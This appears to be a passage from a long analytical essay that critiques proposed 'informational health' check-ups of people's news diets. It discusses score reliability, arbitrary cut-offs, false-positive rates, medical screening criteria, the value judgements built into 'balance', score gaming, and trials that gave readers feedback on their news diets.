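A reliability of 0.69 is often adequate for research on groups, but it leaves a wide margin of error in one person's score. Suppose an assessment with this reliability has an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The typical error in one person's score is 10 × √(1 − 0.69), or 5.6 points, so the 95% margin is about 11 points either way. Someone who scores 60 might really be average. When the same person takes the test twice, both scores contain error, so a change of less than about 15 points could be due to chance.

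Tracking data also vary from month to month. *Search engine effects on news consumption* split its two months of records in half and compared how often each person visited each site in each half. The correlation between the halves was 0.44, or 0.52 without visits that came through Google. These correlations are hard to interpret because most people never visited most of the sites. The study therefore also used the Jaccard index, the number of sites a person visited in both periods divided by the number they visited in either. If someone visits six sites in each month and four are the same, the index is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. The average index was above 0.42 for visits without Google and below 0.24 for visits that came through it.

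People's favourite sites were more consistent than the rest of their reading. This is a reason to prefer the Simpson version of the effective number for repeated check-ups, because a plain count of outlets can change whenever someone follows an unfamiliar link.

A difference between two months can also be a real change. Long explains that separating change from error requires at least three measurements, and that the result depends on assumptions. In one example, scores from neighbouring rounds of a survey correlate at 0.65, and scores from the first and third rounds at 0.60. The usual method estimates a reliability of 0.70 and a very high stability of 0.92. If the true reliability were 0.90, the stability would be only 0.72, and people would have changed much more than the usual method estimates.

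Stability in this sense means that people keep their rank order. If everyone's reading moved ten points to the right, the ranks would stay the same and stability would be perfect. A percentile in a personal report would not show that change either.

### Consistent scores that measure the wrong thing

A reliable measure gives consistent results but can still be wrong, like bathroom scales that always show five kilograms too much. Researchers call a measure valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. A diversity score based on laptop data may be consistently misleading about someone who reads the news on a phone, because the data omit that reading. Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues (2025) call such gaps "tracking undercoverage" in *Uncovering digital trace data biases*.

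A score also depends on the analyst's choices, such as whether to count a visit that lasted three seconds or only one that lasted thirty. Bosch and Revilla (2022), in *Is tracking all that it takes?*, combined such choices for tracking data from Spain, Portugal and Italy and got up to 432 versions of a single measure, such as time spent on political articles. Claassen and Revilla (2026) created 130 versions of a measure of parents' online behaviour and found that other information about the parents explained some versions much better than others.

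Different measures can lead to different conclusions about how people respond to news. In an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, people read articles from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. When the researchers grouped people by the channel they said they preferred, the results suggested that outlets from the other side could persuade fans of partisan news. When the researchers used browsing records instead, they found that people with more polarised diets changed their minds little, and mostly in response to outlets on their own side. The researchers also warn that browsing data may give fairly noisy estimates of an individual's preferences.

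### Where to put the cut-off

Doctors can choose a cut-off for blood pressure by following patients for years and finding the level at which strokes become more common. Nobody has comparable data on information diets, so researchers have had to choose cut-offs in other ways.

One way to set a cut-off is to use the group's median. In *SimTok*, Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models play 20 users of a short-video app, each of whom received five recommended videos per round. They classed a user as being in a filter bubble if the user had watched videos from fewer categories than the median user. This rule can place up to half the users in a bubble, however varied their diets are. If every user doubled the number of categories they watched, their classifications would stay the same.

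The rule can also give perverse results, because the number of users classed as being in a filter bubble can fall when diets narrow. Suppose 11 of the 20 users watch four categories and 9 watch three. The median is four, so the 9 users below it are classed as being in a filter bubble. If two of the 11 then drop from four categories to three, the median falls to three and nobody is below it, so no one is classed as being in a filter bubble.

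In one simulation, entropy fell sharply at first and then partly recovered, while the share of users "in" a filter bubble started low and slowly rose. A report based on entropy could therefore have described an improvement while the median rule indicated a growing problem.

Designers can also choose a cut-off by judgement. Balancer, a browser extension by Munson and colleagues, scored people's reading from 1 (conservative) to 11 (liberal), with 6 as neutral. The scale had 11 points because the designers drew 11 versions of the tightrope walker that displayed the result. Balancer recommended other sites to users who scored below 5 or above 7, but in their analysis Munson and colleagues counted only scores between 5.5 and 6.5 as balanced. A user who scored 6.8 therefore got no recommendations but counted as liberal-leaning in the analysis.

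The narrower band is also small compared with ordinary fluctuations. Among users who began as balanced and had to wait 28 days before seeing any feedback, the change in score over that time had a standard deviation of 0.65. If such changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, a person who starts at exactly 6 has about a 44% chance of being outside the band a month later.

People with extreme scores also tend to get less extreme scores next time, because an unusual month is often partly due to chance. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Among Balancer users who started out leaning conservative, those who had seen no feedback moved an average of 0.83 points towards the liberal end. The group was small, and being in a study or a change in the news could also have affected their reading. But an assessor who retests only people with bad results should expect some improvement even if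 the assessment has no effect.

### Whom to compare a person with

Without a cut-off, an assessor can still tell people how they compare with others, but the result depends on which others are chosen. On Slate's isolation test, for example, the same reader could count as right-leaning by one benchmark and left-leaning by another.

People in the comparison group should also have records of similar length. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the median comparison to 10,000 volunteers in China. Over a week, the share of people in a filter bubble stayed roughly stable among those who watched at least three videos a day and rose steadily among those who watched fewer. Shang and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy users don't necessarily have narrow tastes.

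The measure counts categories, so light users tend to score lower whatever their tastes. Someone who watches two videos a day can see at most 14 categories in a week, while someone who watches 50 a day could see all 37 broad categories in the data. An assessor could avoid this by comparing light users with each other, or by drawing a random sample of the same size from each person's records.

### How many warnings would be false

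Even a fairly accurate test can give mostly false warnings if few people have the condition. Consider a hypothetical test for filter bubbles with a sensitivity of 80%, which means that it flags 80% of people who are in one. Its specificity is also 80%, so it clears 80% of people who are not. If 10% of 1,000 users are in a filter bubble, the results are:

| | In a filter bubble | Not in one | Total |
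|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Cleared | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 people flagged (31%) are in a filter bubble, and the other 180 are flagged wrongly. A negative result is more trustworthy, since only 20 of the 740 people cleared (3%) are in a filter bubble.

Testing the flagged people again would help if the errors were independent. The second test would then flag 64 of the 80 real cases and 36 of the 180 false ones, so 64% of the people flagged twice would be in a filter bubble. But if the first result was wrong because the person reads the news on an untracked phone, the second will probably be wrong for the same reason.

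These figures depend on how the condition is defined, because the definition determines how many people have it. In the Facebook data for 2020, about 51% of users got at least half of their feed from like-minded sources, and about 21% got at least three-quarters. With the same 80% accuracy, a warning would be right 81% of the time under the looser definition and 51% of the time under the stricter one.

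The same arithmetic applies to individual articles. Lisa Oswald of Goethe University Frankfurt reports that visits to untrustworthy sources made up less than 1% of German adults' media diets in desktop browsing data from 2017 and 2024. Suppose 10 of a person's 1,000 visits are to such sources, and software correctly classifies 95% of untrustworthy visits and 95% of all others. It would flag about 59 visits as untrustworthy, about 50 of them wrongly. The person would be told that 6% of their reading was untrustworthy when the true figure was 1%.

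No one can yet calculate the real accuracy of a test for filter bubbles. That would require a group of people already known to be in or out of a filter bubble, and finding this out for even one person takes an experiment on each platform they use.

### How the assessment compares with medical screening

Medicine has had rules for offering tests to apparently healthy people since the World Health Organization published Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968). Parts of it came from earlier works, as Schielen (2025) shows in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*, but its ten principles are still widely used. The *ISNS General Guidelines for Neonatal Bloodspot Screening 2025* treat them as the framework for responsible screening of newborns.

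An informational health assessment would currently satisfy few of them:

| Wilson and Jungner's principle | Informational health assessment |
|---|---|
| The condition is an important health problem | Disputed |
| There is an accepted treatment | No |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment exist | No |
| The condition has a recognisable early stage | Unknown |
| There is a suitable test | Only for parts of a diet, with unknown accuracy |
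| People find the test acceptable | Uncertain, because it needs private records |
| Doctors understand how the condition develops | No equivalent knowledge |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | No |
| The cost is reasonable | Unknown |
| Testing is a continuing process | Yes, the proposal is for regular check-ups |

The most basic gap is that there is no agreed condition to diagnose. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes a definition by Michiels and colleagues, under which a user is in a filter bubble if their recommendations have become less diverse in any respect because of choices made by those involved in the recommendations. By this definition, a person whose recommendations have always been extremely narrow isn't in a filter bubble, though the median rule would probably place them in one. The definition is also very easy to meet, because one decline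 is enough. If an assessor tracks five independent measures and nothing has really changed, each still has an even chance of falling, so at least one will fall about 97% of the time.

There is no proven treatment for a poor information diet. Turning down personalisation might widen a person's feed, but that would not necessarily improve their informational health. Munson and colleagues note that balanced news can sometimes make people's views more polarised.

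Screening has to meet a high standard because the person didn't come with a complaint. *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases* explains that screening differs from ordinary care because the test is "offered unrequested", and that early detection should do more good than harm. The standard applies fully when a news app invites all its users to take an assessment, but less strongly when someone seeks one out because they are worried about their reading.

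Even for medical check-ups, the evidence is mixed. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about the clinical effectiveness of screening* summarises a review that pooled eight randomised trials with 139,290 participants. People offered general check-ups were about as likely to die of cancer as those who weren't (risk ratio 1.02, where 1 means no difference), although check-ups led to more diagnoses. A newer review, *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of general health checks in adults*, found no consistent evidence from randomised trials that check-ups substantially reduce deaths, major cardiovascular events or hospital admissions. It did find earlier detection of chronic conditions and modest improvements in risk factors such as those for heart disease.

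*Predictors of all-cause mortality among 514,866 participants* cites contrary evidence from two nationwide studies, in Korea and Taiwan, that linked check-ups to lower death rates. These studies may be more relevant to Japan than European trials, but they weren't randomised, and people who attend check-ups may already take better care of themselves.

These results should make an assessor cautious about what counts as success, because an assessment could find many one-sided diets, and even make some more varied, without leaving anyone better informed. The newer review suggests that check-ups help older people and those at higher risk more than the general population. An informational health assessment might similarly help people with very one-sided diets most, but 鳥海 and colleagues expect those people to have little motive to attend.

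### Informing without diagnosing

A defender of the assessment could reply that it doesn't need to diagnose anything. A bank statement shows people where their money went without judging their finances, and many people find it useful. Similarly, the assessment could report that "70 of the 100 articles you opened came from one portal" without defining a disease, setting a cut-off or recommending a treatment. Toriumi and Yamamoto partly describe it this way, as a way for people to see what they have been exposed to, which might motivate them to change their habits.

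This is a good defence of the results on diversity and credibility, provided that the figures are accurate and the report doesn't call them healthy or unhealthy. But telling someone how far they are "afflicted" by a filter bubble is a diagnosis, which the argument defends poorly. Toriumi and Yamamoto also compare the assessment to medical check-ups, which, unlike bank statements, detect problems early and help people decide on treatment.

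Design choices can make feedback judgmental even when its wording is neutral. Munson and colleagues distinguish descriptive feedback, such as a chart of what a person read, from normative feedback, which shows what they ought to do. Balancer deliberately used normative feedback by showing a tightrope walker who looked ready to fall when someone's reading was too one-sided. A red bar or a sad face would have much the same effect.

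### What an honest report would contain

An honest report would give ranges, state how much of the diet it covers, and show several measures side by side. Here is an example for an invented reader:

| Part of the report | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 100 news articles opened in one laptop's browser in May. No data from phone, television or print. |
| Political lean | 12 of 20 political articles leaned left. Your usual share is probably between 29% and 85%. |
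| Source diversity | 3.6 effective outlets by entropy (probably 3.3 to 4.3 over a longer period), or 3.3 by the Simpson index. |
| Source credibility | We have ratings for half of the articles. Of these, 10% came from outlets rated below 60. For all 100 articles, the figure could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. |
| Filter bubble | Not tested. This would require a comparison with an unpersonalised feed. |
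| Comparison group | Users with 80 to 120 recorded articles in May. |
| Method | Names of the raters, dates of the ratings, formulas, and the shortest visit that counts. |

The ranges for lean and diversity allow for clustered visits, using the same design effect of 2.5. They don't allow for mislabelled articles, which would make the scores less certain. An assessor who doesn't want to guess the design effect can estimate the range from the record. Software draws whole days at random from the record, allowing repeats, until it has as many days as the original, then recalculates the score. It does this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores give an approximate range. Keeping each day's articles together allows for most of the clustering.

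The assessor should also repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices, such as a different rater or a different minimum length for visits. If the reader's lean is left of centre in every version, the assessor can report that with some confidence. If the lean changes sides between versions, the assessor should report both results.

A report on a second check-up should describe a change only if it is larger than chance would produce. Someone who opened fewer than ten news articles in two months should get a list of those articles instead of a score.

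## The value judgements in a "balanced" diet

An assessor who reports honest ranges and avoids cut-offs still makes value judgements, because someone has to decide which differences between sources matter. Toriumi and Yamamoto want to present diversity and credibility results "as objective data". Whether this is possible depends on what "objective" means.

### Three meanings of "objective"

People call a number objective for at least three reasons:

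- **It is reproducible.** Two assessors who follow the same procedure get the same number. Anyone who applies the entropy formula to a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 articles gets 3.6 effective outlets, whatever their politics. An assessment can meet this standard if the assessor publishes the rules and saves the labels.
- **It is accurate.** The number measures what its name says. The figure of 3.6 accurately describes how evenly the recorded articles are spread over outlets. Under the heading "diversity of your information diet" it would be inaccurate, because it leaves out television, conversation and viewpoints. An assessor can often meet this standard by choosing a more modest name.
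- **It is value-free.** The number doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is good or important. An assessment can't fully meet this standard.

A defender could reply that medicine has the same limitation. Doctors measure temperature because they care about fever, but a patient's temperature of 39°C is still a fact. This reply is fair for a count of outlets but weaker for diversity, because an assessor first has to decide which differences matter, such as whether two socialist parties represent one viewpoint or two.

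Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020), in a manifesto on news recommendation by 22 researchers, call diversity "an inherently normative concept" and accept that it has no gold-standard measure. When Japan's communications ministry relicensed terrestrial television in 2008, it required channels to give at least 10% of their weekly programming to educational programmes and 20% to cultural ones. Anyone can check whether a channel met those quotas, but setting them took a value judgement that no measurement could have settled. Toriumi and Yamamoto want some large platforms to set similar ratios for themselves.

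### What different theories of democracy require

One common reason for wanting people to have balanced diets is that democracy needs informed citizens. But theorists of democracy disagree about what citizens need to know. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, worked out what news recommendation systems should do under different theories. Applied to a person's diet, they imply roughly the following:

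| Theory | What citizens do | What a good diet contains |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Live as they choose and vote | Whatever the person wants, plus the main issues at election time and warnings of crises |
| Participatory | Take an active part in politics | The main political issues, with viewpoints in proportion to their place in society |
| Deliberative | Reason together and reconsider their opinions | Competing viewpoints on equal terms, in a mostly calm and rational tone |
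| Critical | Challenge existing power | Extra attention to marginalised voices, including emotional and provocative ones |

Under the liberal theory, it can be fine for someone to watch mostly cat videos if they freely choose to. Helberger even suggests that a filter bubble could be an "expertise bubble" that helps someone who follows a single subject become an expert on it. Under the participatory theory, the person watching mostly cat videos would be neglecting their duties as a citizen. But even participatory and critical theorists could welcome some filter bubbles, because members of a marginalised group may need a place to talk among themselves before they speak in public.

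Under the deliberative theory, diversity also depends partly on the reader. Helberger explains that a truly diverse recommendation, on this view, challenges the particular individual. A socialist and a conservative who read the same articles would therefore deserve different scores, so an assessor would have to record people's opinions as well as their reading.

These four theories are not the only ones. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* criticises research on news recommendation for relying on a narrow set of liberal and deliberative theories and often ignoring agonism, the view that conflict between political opponents is a permanent and legitimate part of democracy. An agonist might value a fiercely partisan newspaper that would lose points for its tone in a deliberative assessment.

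Toriumi and Yamamoto combine two of these theories without saying so. Their later definition of informational health as the state that each person aspires to is liberal, but their argument for balance is mostly deliberative. The 2022 statement describes democracy as a dialogue based on careful thought, and cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that democracy requires exposure to different outlooks and shared experiences. Someone who aspires to read only about baseball therefore meets their definition of health, even though their argument for balance implies that such a diet is unhealthy.

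### One diet, conflicting verdicts

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) turns these theories into formulas, in an early version of the *RADio* framework. Its Representation measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a target mix of opinions (P) and the mix a person is shown (Q), so 0 is a perfect match and higher scores mean a worse one. Only the target changes between theories. For the participatory theory, the target is each opinion's share of all available news, which stands in for society. For the deliberative theory, all opinions get equal shares. For the critical theory, the assessor inverts the shares so that the rarest opinions get the most space.

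Suppose that 60% of the available articles about a tax reform support it, 30% oppose it and 10% propose a different reform. A reader's articles are split in exactly the same way. The participatory score is 0, which is perfect. The deliberative score is:

⅓ log₂(0.333 ÷ 0.6) + ⅓ log₂(0.333 ÷ 0.3) + ⅓ log₂(0.333 ÷ 0.1) = −0.28 + 0.05 + 0.58 = 0.35

A deliberative assessor would therefore advise the reader to even out the three positions. If the reader did so, the two scores would move in opposite directions:

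| Reader's split | Participatory (target 60/30/10) | Deliberative (equal thirds) | Critical (target 10/30/60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.29 |
| Equal thirds | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

All six numbers are reproducible, and a longer or more accurate record would not show which column to use. Vrijenhoek and colleagues hold that no theory is inherently better than the others and leave the choice to each media company. A personal assessment could likewise let the person choose, or show several results with the reasoning behind each.

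Applying this measure to one person has two further problems. Vrijenhoek and colleagues designed it for recommendation systems, and they want all the recommendations together, not each one, to cover the full range of opinion, so a society of readers with different one-sided diets might pass. The participatory target also includes any bias in the available news. If newspapers give 10% of their space to an opinion that 30% of the public holds, a reader whose diet has the same proportions as the newspapers still gets a perfect score.

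### When balance is misleading

False balance means giving similar weight to positions with very unequal evidence. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff documented a well-known example in a 2004 study of how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. Just over half of the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural, although most climate scientists accepted the first.

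A score that rewards equal exposure would encourage the same mistake. Suppose a reader has seen 48 articles explaining that vaccines do not alter DNA and two claiming that they do. The deliberative target implies that the reader should see many more of the false articles. Toriumi and Yamamoto themselves cite evidence suggesting that this could do harm. In a 2020 survey of 8,001 people in Britain and the United States, the share who planned to be vaccinated against Covid fell by about 6% in each country after people saw false claims of this kind.

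Diversity and credibility scores can therefore conflict. Suppose someone divides their reading equally among four outlets, each with a credibility rating of 90. They then add a fifth outlet, rated 20, and divide their reading equally among all five. The effective number of outlets rises from 4 to 5, but the average credibility falls from 90 to 76. A combined score could go either way:

| Points for each effective outlet | Before | After |
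|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 + 40 = 130 | 76 + 50 = 126 |
| 20 | 90 + 80 = 170 | 76 + 100 = 176 |

To choose between 10 and 20 points, the assessor has to decide how much unreliable news is an acceptable price for another source.

An assessor could avoid this by counting diversity only among outlets that meet a minimum credibility rating. But the raters would then decide which outlets can contribute to a balanced diet, and critics already accuse NewsGuard of political bias. If raters give one side's outlets lower marks, fairly or not, people on that side will find it harder to score well with the outlets they like.

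A more sensible assessment would treat disputes about facts differently from disputes about values. Whether a vaccine alters DNA is a question of evidence, so there is little reason to want equal exposure to both sides. But the question of whether employers should require vaccination is partly about values, and someone who has heard only one side has missed part of the debate. Many articles contain both kinds of claim, so an assessor would have to separate them.

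Toriumi and Yamamoto point out that it is often unclear whether a story is false when it first appears, and that people tend to dismiss inconvenient facts as fake news. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that Covid was man-made. It stopped in May, when the virus's origin was still in dispute. An assessment that marked people down in March for reading such claims would have seemed premature by June.

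A perfect credibility score may not be the right aim. In slides for a communications ministry study group, 山本 (Yamamoto) wonders whether a completely clean information environment might be unhealthy and a moderately dirty one healthier. Yamamoto also mentions psychological inoculation, which aims to build resistance to false claims before people meet them. Inoculation presents the claims with warnings and explanations, so it is a poor argument for reading unreliable sites without help.

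### The case for balance

The best argument for varied sources is that any outlet can miss important stories, and its readers usually have no way of knowing which ones. This argument doesn't require treating all sides equally. If three outlets each independently miss 20% of important stories, someone who reads all three misses only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). In practice the benefit is smaller, because outlets that share owners, political assumptions or news agency copy tend to miss the same stories. This is a reason to prefer a measure that includes the distance between sources.

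Varied reading may also improve people's thinking. Bernstein and colleagues cite psychological research in which exposure to diverse viewpoints helped critical thinking and problem solving. Someone who has never come across a good argument for the other side also can't judge how strong their own argument is.

Toriumi and Yamamoto add an argument from the Japanese constitution. Its main source is a 1989 Supreme Court decision in a case brought by Lawrence Repeta, an American lawyer, after a judge refused to let him take notes at a trial. The court held that people need opportunities to encounter "various opinions, knowledge and information freely", both to develop their own thoughts and personalities and to make democracy work. It derived this freedom from Article 21, which protects freedom of expression.

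Toriumi and Yamamoto call this the "freedom to know" and contrast it with a "freedom to eat selectively", which Article 13 may protect as part of the pursuit of happiness. They emphasise the word "various". If democracy depends on people's freedom to take in various opinions, informational health is more than a personal preference. Yamamoto asks whether filter bubbles restrict this freedom by reducing people's opportunities to encounter different opinions. The slides also suggest that Article 25, which guarantees a minimum standard of "wholesome and cultured living", might oblige the state to help people have a healthy information environment.

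The argument supports access to various opinions better than it supports balanced consumption, because the freedom to take in opinions includes the freedom to ignore them. Repeta also faced a restriction by a court, whereas platforms are private companies, so extending the principle to them requires a further argument.

Even so, the freedom to know is about opportunity, so it is a good reason to measure exposure, especially what an algorithm has removed from a person's feed without telling them. Someone who discovers that a platform hid most of their local news can decide whether they want it back. The freedom to know is a much weaker reason to mark down someone who sees varied headlines but opens only the sports reports.

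### Why a number can hide a judgement

If a friend tells someone they read too much of one newspaper, that person can ask why. A diversity score of 62 out of 100 is harder to argue with, although its designers may have made the same judgement when they chose its categories and weights.

The historian Theodore Porter examined this kind of authority in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that officials often turn to fixed quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their personal judgement. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed increasingly formal cost-benefit analyses as opponents challenged its projects. Strict rules make favouritism harder, but they can also make a policy choice look like a calculation.

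Providers of informational health assessments would be telling people that their political reading was one-sided, so many of those people would suspect political motives. Publishing the formula would reassure them that the assessor had treated everyone alike, but it wouldn't show that the formula itself was politically neutral.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens studied commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into a common measure. Commensuration makes comparison easy, but people can lose sight of whatever the measure leaves out. A person with a score of 62 might have unreliable sources, few sources or sources that all agree, which are very different problems. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn of a similar danger in their own formulas, the "Formalism Trap", in which designers treat a formula as if it captured the full meaning of a contested social concept. Their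 remedy is to explain how each measure works, which data it uses and how people should and should not interpret it.

### What happens when people aim at the score

A score can become a worse measure of what it was meant to track once people have a reason to raise it. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Espeland and Michael Sauder documented it in American law schools, which changed their behaviour to rise in a magazine's rankings. Some raised their employment figures by giving their own graduates temporary jobs.

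A reader could easily raise a diversity score without learning anything. Suppose the reader with the 40/30/20/10 split opens one article at each of ten new outlets and closes each one immediately. The entropy version of the effective number rises from 3.6 to 5.4, and the Simpson version from 3.3 to 4.0. An assessor could ignore very short visits, but the reader could then leave the pages open without reading them.

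Platforms have more ways to game the score. If it counted everything in a feed, a platform could add varied articles at the bottom, where few people would see them. If it counted topics, the platform could add gardening and astrology without showing anyone an opposing political view. Toriumi and Yamamoto hope that greater transparency will lead platforms to compete over informational health, but competition would also give platforms a stronger motive to game the score. Even a platform that sincerely pursued a high score could do harm. Bernstein and colleagues warn that "uncritically maximizing an arbitrary measure of diversity" can fragment and polarise the supply of news.

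People have the least reason to game the assessment when the report is private and nothing depends on it, because they would mostly be deceiving themselves. If schools, employers or insurers began asking for the score, people would have more reason to game it, and the records would become less accurate. Keeping the assessment voluntary therefore protects the accuracy of the data as well as people's freedom.

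### Who should run the assessment

In their 2022 statement, Toriumi and Yamamoto insist most firmly that the government must not conduct the check-up, define informational health or impose it on people. They warn that direct intervention could lead to "information health fascism", and they also warn against "ideological rectification" and "brainwashing" in the name of a digital diet. They acknowledge that specialists could influence the thinking of the people they advise. In version 2.1, from October 2024, they still oppose strict legal controls on platforms, partly because these could lead to state censorship.

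The ban on government operation is sensible, but the boundary between operating assessments and supporting them is not entirely clear. The statement gives the government a role in "lateral" support, such as literacy education. If a ministry funded only assessments that used one definition of balance, it would influence which definition assessments adopt without running any.

Every other candidate has a conflict of interest or a practical weakness:

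| Who runs it | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A platform | Already has detailed records | Would be judging its own algorithm, and sees only its own part of the diet |
| A news organisation | Knows the news well | Would be rating itself and its competitors |
| A university or charity | Has less commercial interest | Needs records from platforms and money from funders |
| Software on the person's own device | Keeps the records private | Still contains its designers' choices |

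Toriumi and Yamamoto propose that neutral third parties should rate the credibility of media and publish their standards, and that platforms should not choose the ratings arbitrarily. The whole assessment could be divided in a similar way. Platforms would supply the records, an independent body would publish and test the software, and each person would choose the raters and the target. Someone who wanted a liberal report could compare their diet with their own goals, while someone else could compare theirs with an equal mix of views. This would stop any single organisation from choosing the values for everyone, although the results would still depend on value judgements.

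### Whether platforms have a reason to help

Platforms would have to cooperate, and Toriumi and Yamamoto argue that they could gain from doing so. Their main evidence comes from the Japanese news app Gunosy. They report that retention in 2019 was 0.28 higher among users who viewed diverse articles than among matched users who viewed homogeneous ones, and 0.17 higher in 2021. If these are differences in the share of users who kept using the app, they amount to 28 and 17 percentage points, which is a lot for any business. The standard errors are 0.004 and 0.0071, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

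But a small standard error doesn't rule out bias. The results table labels the diverse readers the "intervention group", although nobody intervened in what they read. The paper also doesn't list the characteristics used for matching.

*Analysis on the relationship between diversity of consumed news articles and user activity* (Sasaki, Okura and Ono, 2022) found that people with more diverse reading were more likely to keep using a popular news app. These people also read more articles and visited more often, so the amount they read is the most obvious alternative explanation for why they kept using it. *New Diversity Assessment in News Service Considering User Engagement and Popularity* (Sonoda, Seki and Toriumi) likewise found that people who viewed more articles tended to have more diverse reading.

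In an invented example, an app has 500 heavy users, of whom 80% stay, and 500 light users, of whom 40% stay. Diversity has no effect on anyone's decision, but 400 of the heavy users and only 100 of the light users read diverse articles. Of the 500 diverse readers, 360 (72%) stay, compared with 240 (48%) of the other 500. This gap of 24 percentage points arises only because heavy users are more likely both to read diverse articles and to stay. Matching people on how much they read would remove it.

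The link between article diversity and retention may also differ for the people an assessment most needs to reach. *Effect of Article Diversity on retention rates in Online News Service* (Suganuma, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022) found lower retention among readers of homogeneous articles, but suggested that people who prefer extremely homogeneous articles behave differently. If such people are content with their favourite subject, a platform could lose them by varying their feed.

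Experiments are a better guide because the researchers decide who gets the more varied articles. Toriumi and Yamamoto cite *User Experiments on the Effect of the Diversity of Consumption* (Sonoda, Toriumi and Nakajima, 2024) as evidence that some algorithms can increase diversity without reducing click rates. That would remove one objection to varied feeds. But a platform can get clicks and loyal users from a mix of sport, food and celebrity news, so it may not have a commercial reason to include opposing political views.

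Users might pay for assessments if platforms won't. Koguchi and Jitsuzumi (2023), in *Analysis of the acceptability of the "information health" concept*, examine whether the public would accept the idea and whether those who benefit could pay for it. They extended the work to other countries in *Intentions Toward the Information Consumption Environment* (2025). If users paid, providers would have less reason to please advertisers or platforms. But this would favour people who already worry about their information diets, and could give providers a reason to keep them worried.

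Public acceptance matters for a voluntary service, but it can't determine what a balanced diet is. If 80% of people were happy to be scored against equal exposure to both sides, that would be a good reason to offer them the score, but it would not show that the other 20% had unhealthy diets.

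## What happens when people are shown their results

Toriumi and Yamamoto expect that people who can see their information diets may want to change them. Researchers can test this by giving some people feedback and comparing what they read afterwards with what others read. Few such trials exist, and each has tested only one part of an assessment, such as a score for political balance or ratings of the outlets a person follows. In most of them, people who only received information barely changed what they read or whom they followed. The largest changes came when people could act immediately.

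### A tightrope walker for political balance

Balancer, the browser extension by Munson and colleagues, showed a cartoon of a tightrope walker whose pole had a red block for conservative reading on one end and a blue block for liberal reading on the other. If one block outweighed the other, the pole tilted and the walker looked increasingly distressed. A small version stayed in the corner of the browser and could be clicked to enlarge it. In a University of Washington announcement before the 2012 election, Munson said he was surprised at "just how slanted my own reading behavior was".

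By November 2012, 990 people had installed the extension and completed its survey. Of these, 736 were men, 181 were women, and the rest didn't say. Their average political position was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (strongly liberal) to 7 (strongly conservative).

Some users saw the walker immediately, while a control group saw a 28-day countdown first. The extension also collected the previous month's visits from the browser's history, so Munson and colleagues could compare each group's reading in the 28 days before and after installation. They needed the control group because joining a study about balance might change people's reading even without feedback, and a big news story could push everyone's reading to one side.

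The table shows the average change in score, on Balancer's scale from 1 (conservative) to 11 (liberal):

| Reading before installation | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Leaned liberal | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| Balanced | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Leaned conservative | +0.83 | +0.99 |

Only the difference among liberal-leaning readers was statistically significant. There were about 40 conservative-leaning readers in total, too few to detect a small effect.

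Liberal-leaning readers who got feedback moved 0.13 points further toward neutral than those who got none. The median liberal-leaning reader started at 7.30, which is 1.3 points from the neutral score of 6, so the feedback closed about a tenth of the gap. For someone who made 187 visits to listed sites in four weeks, that equals about four extra visits a month to a strongly conservative site such as Fox News, or 20 to a neutral one such as ABC News. Most people hardly changed, but a few changed a lot, and Munson and colleagues couldn't predict who would respond from age, gender, ideology or personality.

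The walker may not have caused even this small change. Users with one-sided scores also got recommendations for neutral sites or sites on the other side. The control group got neither scores nor recommendations, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

### Knowing about an echo chamber without leaving it

A person can accept that they are in an echo chamber and do nothing about it. Gillani and colleagues found some signs of this in 2017 with Social Mirror, a web application that displayed a network of about 900 Twitter accounts that had discussed the previous year's US election. Users explored the network and guessed which dot was their own account. The application then revealed their true position and gave them a score from 0 to 1 for the political diversity of their connections. Gillani and colleagues randomly assigned each user to one of three versions:

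- a network of grey dots (32 users);
- the same network with right-leaning accounts in red and left-leaning ones in blue (26 users);
- the coloured network plus up to five accounts from the other side to follow, with a preview of how each would raise the user's score (35 users).

After using the coloured network, people believed more strongly that their political contacts shared their views. Their answers on a five-point scale rose by 0.42 points more than those of people who saw grey dots. But three weeks later, the accounts they followed had become slightly less diverse compared with the grey group's. Gillani and colleagues suggest that some users may have felt admitting the imbalance was enough.

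The recommendations had roughly the opposite effect. A week later, people who received them were following slightly more diverse accounts than the grey group. But they had become less convinced that they were in an echo chamber, and slightly less willing to talk to someone with different views.

These findings are fragile. Only 53 of the 93 users completed both surveys, and the median session lasted less than six minutes. The drop in diversity after three weeks was 0.004, about a fortieth of the standard deviation between users. None of the three groups differed significantly from 81 similar Twitter users whom the researchers had never contacted. Significant differences appear only when the small groups are compared with each other, and with so many comparisons, a few would probably arise by chance.

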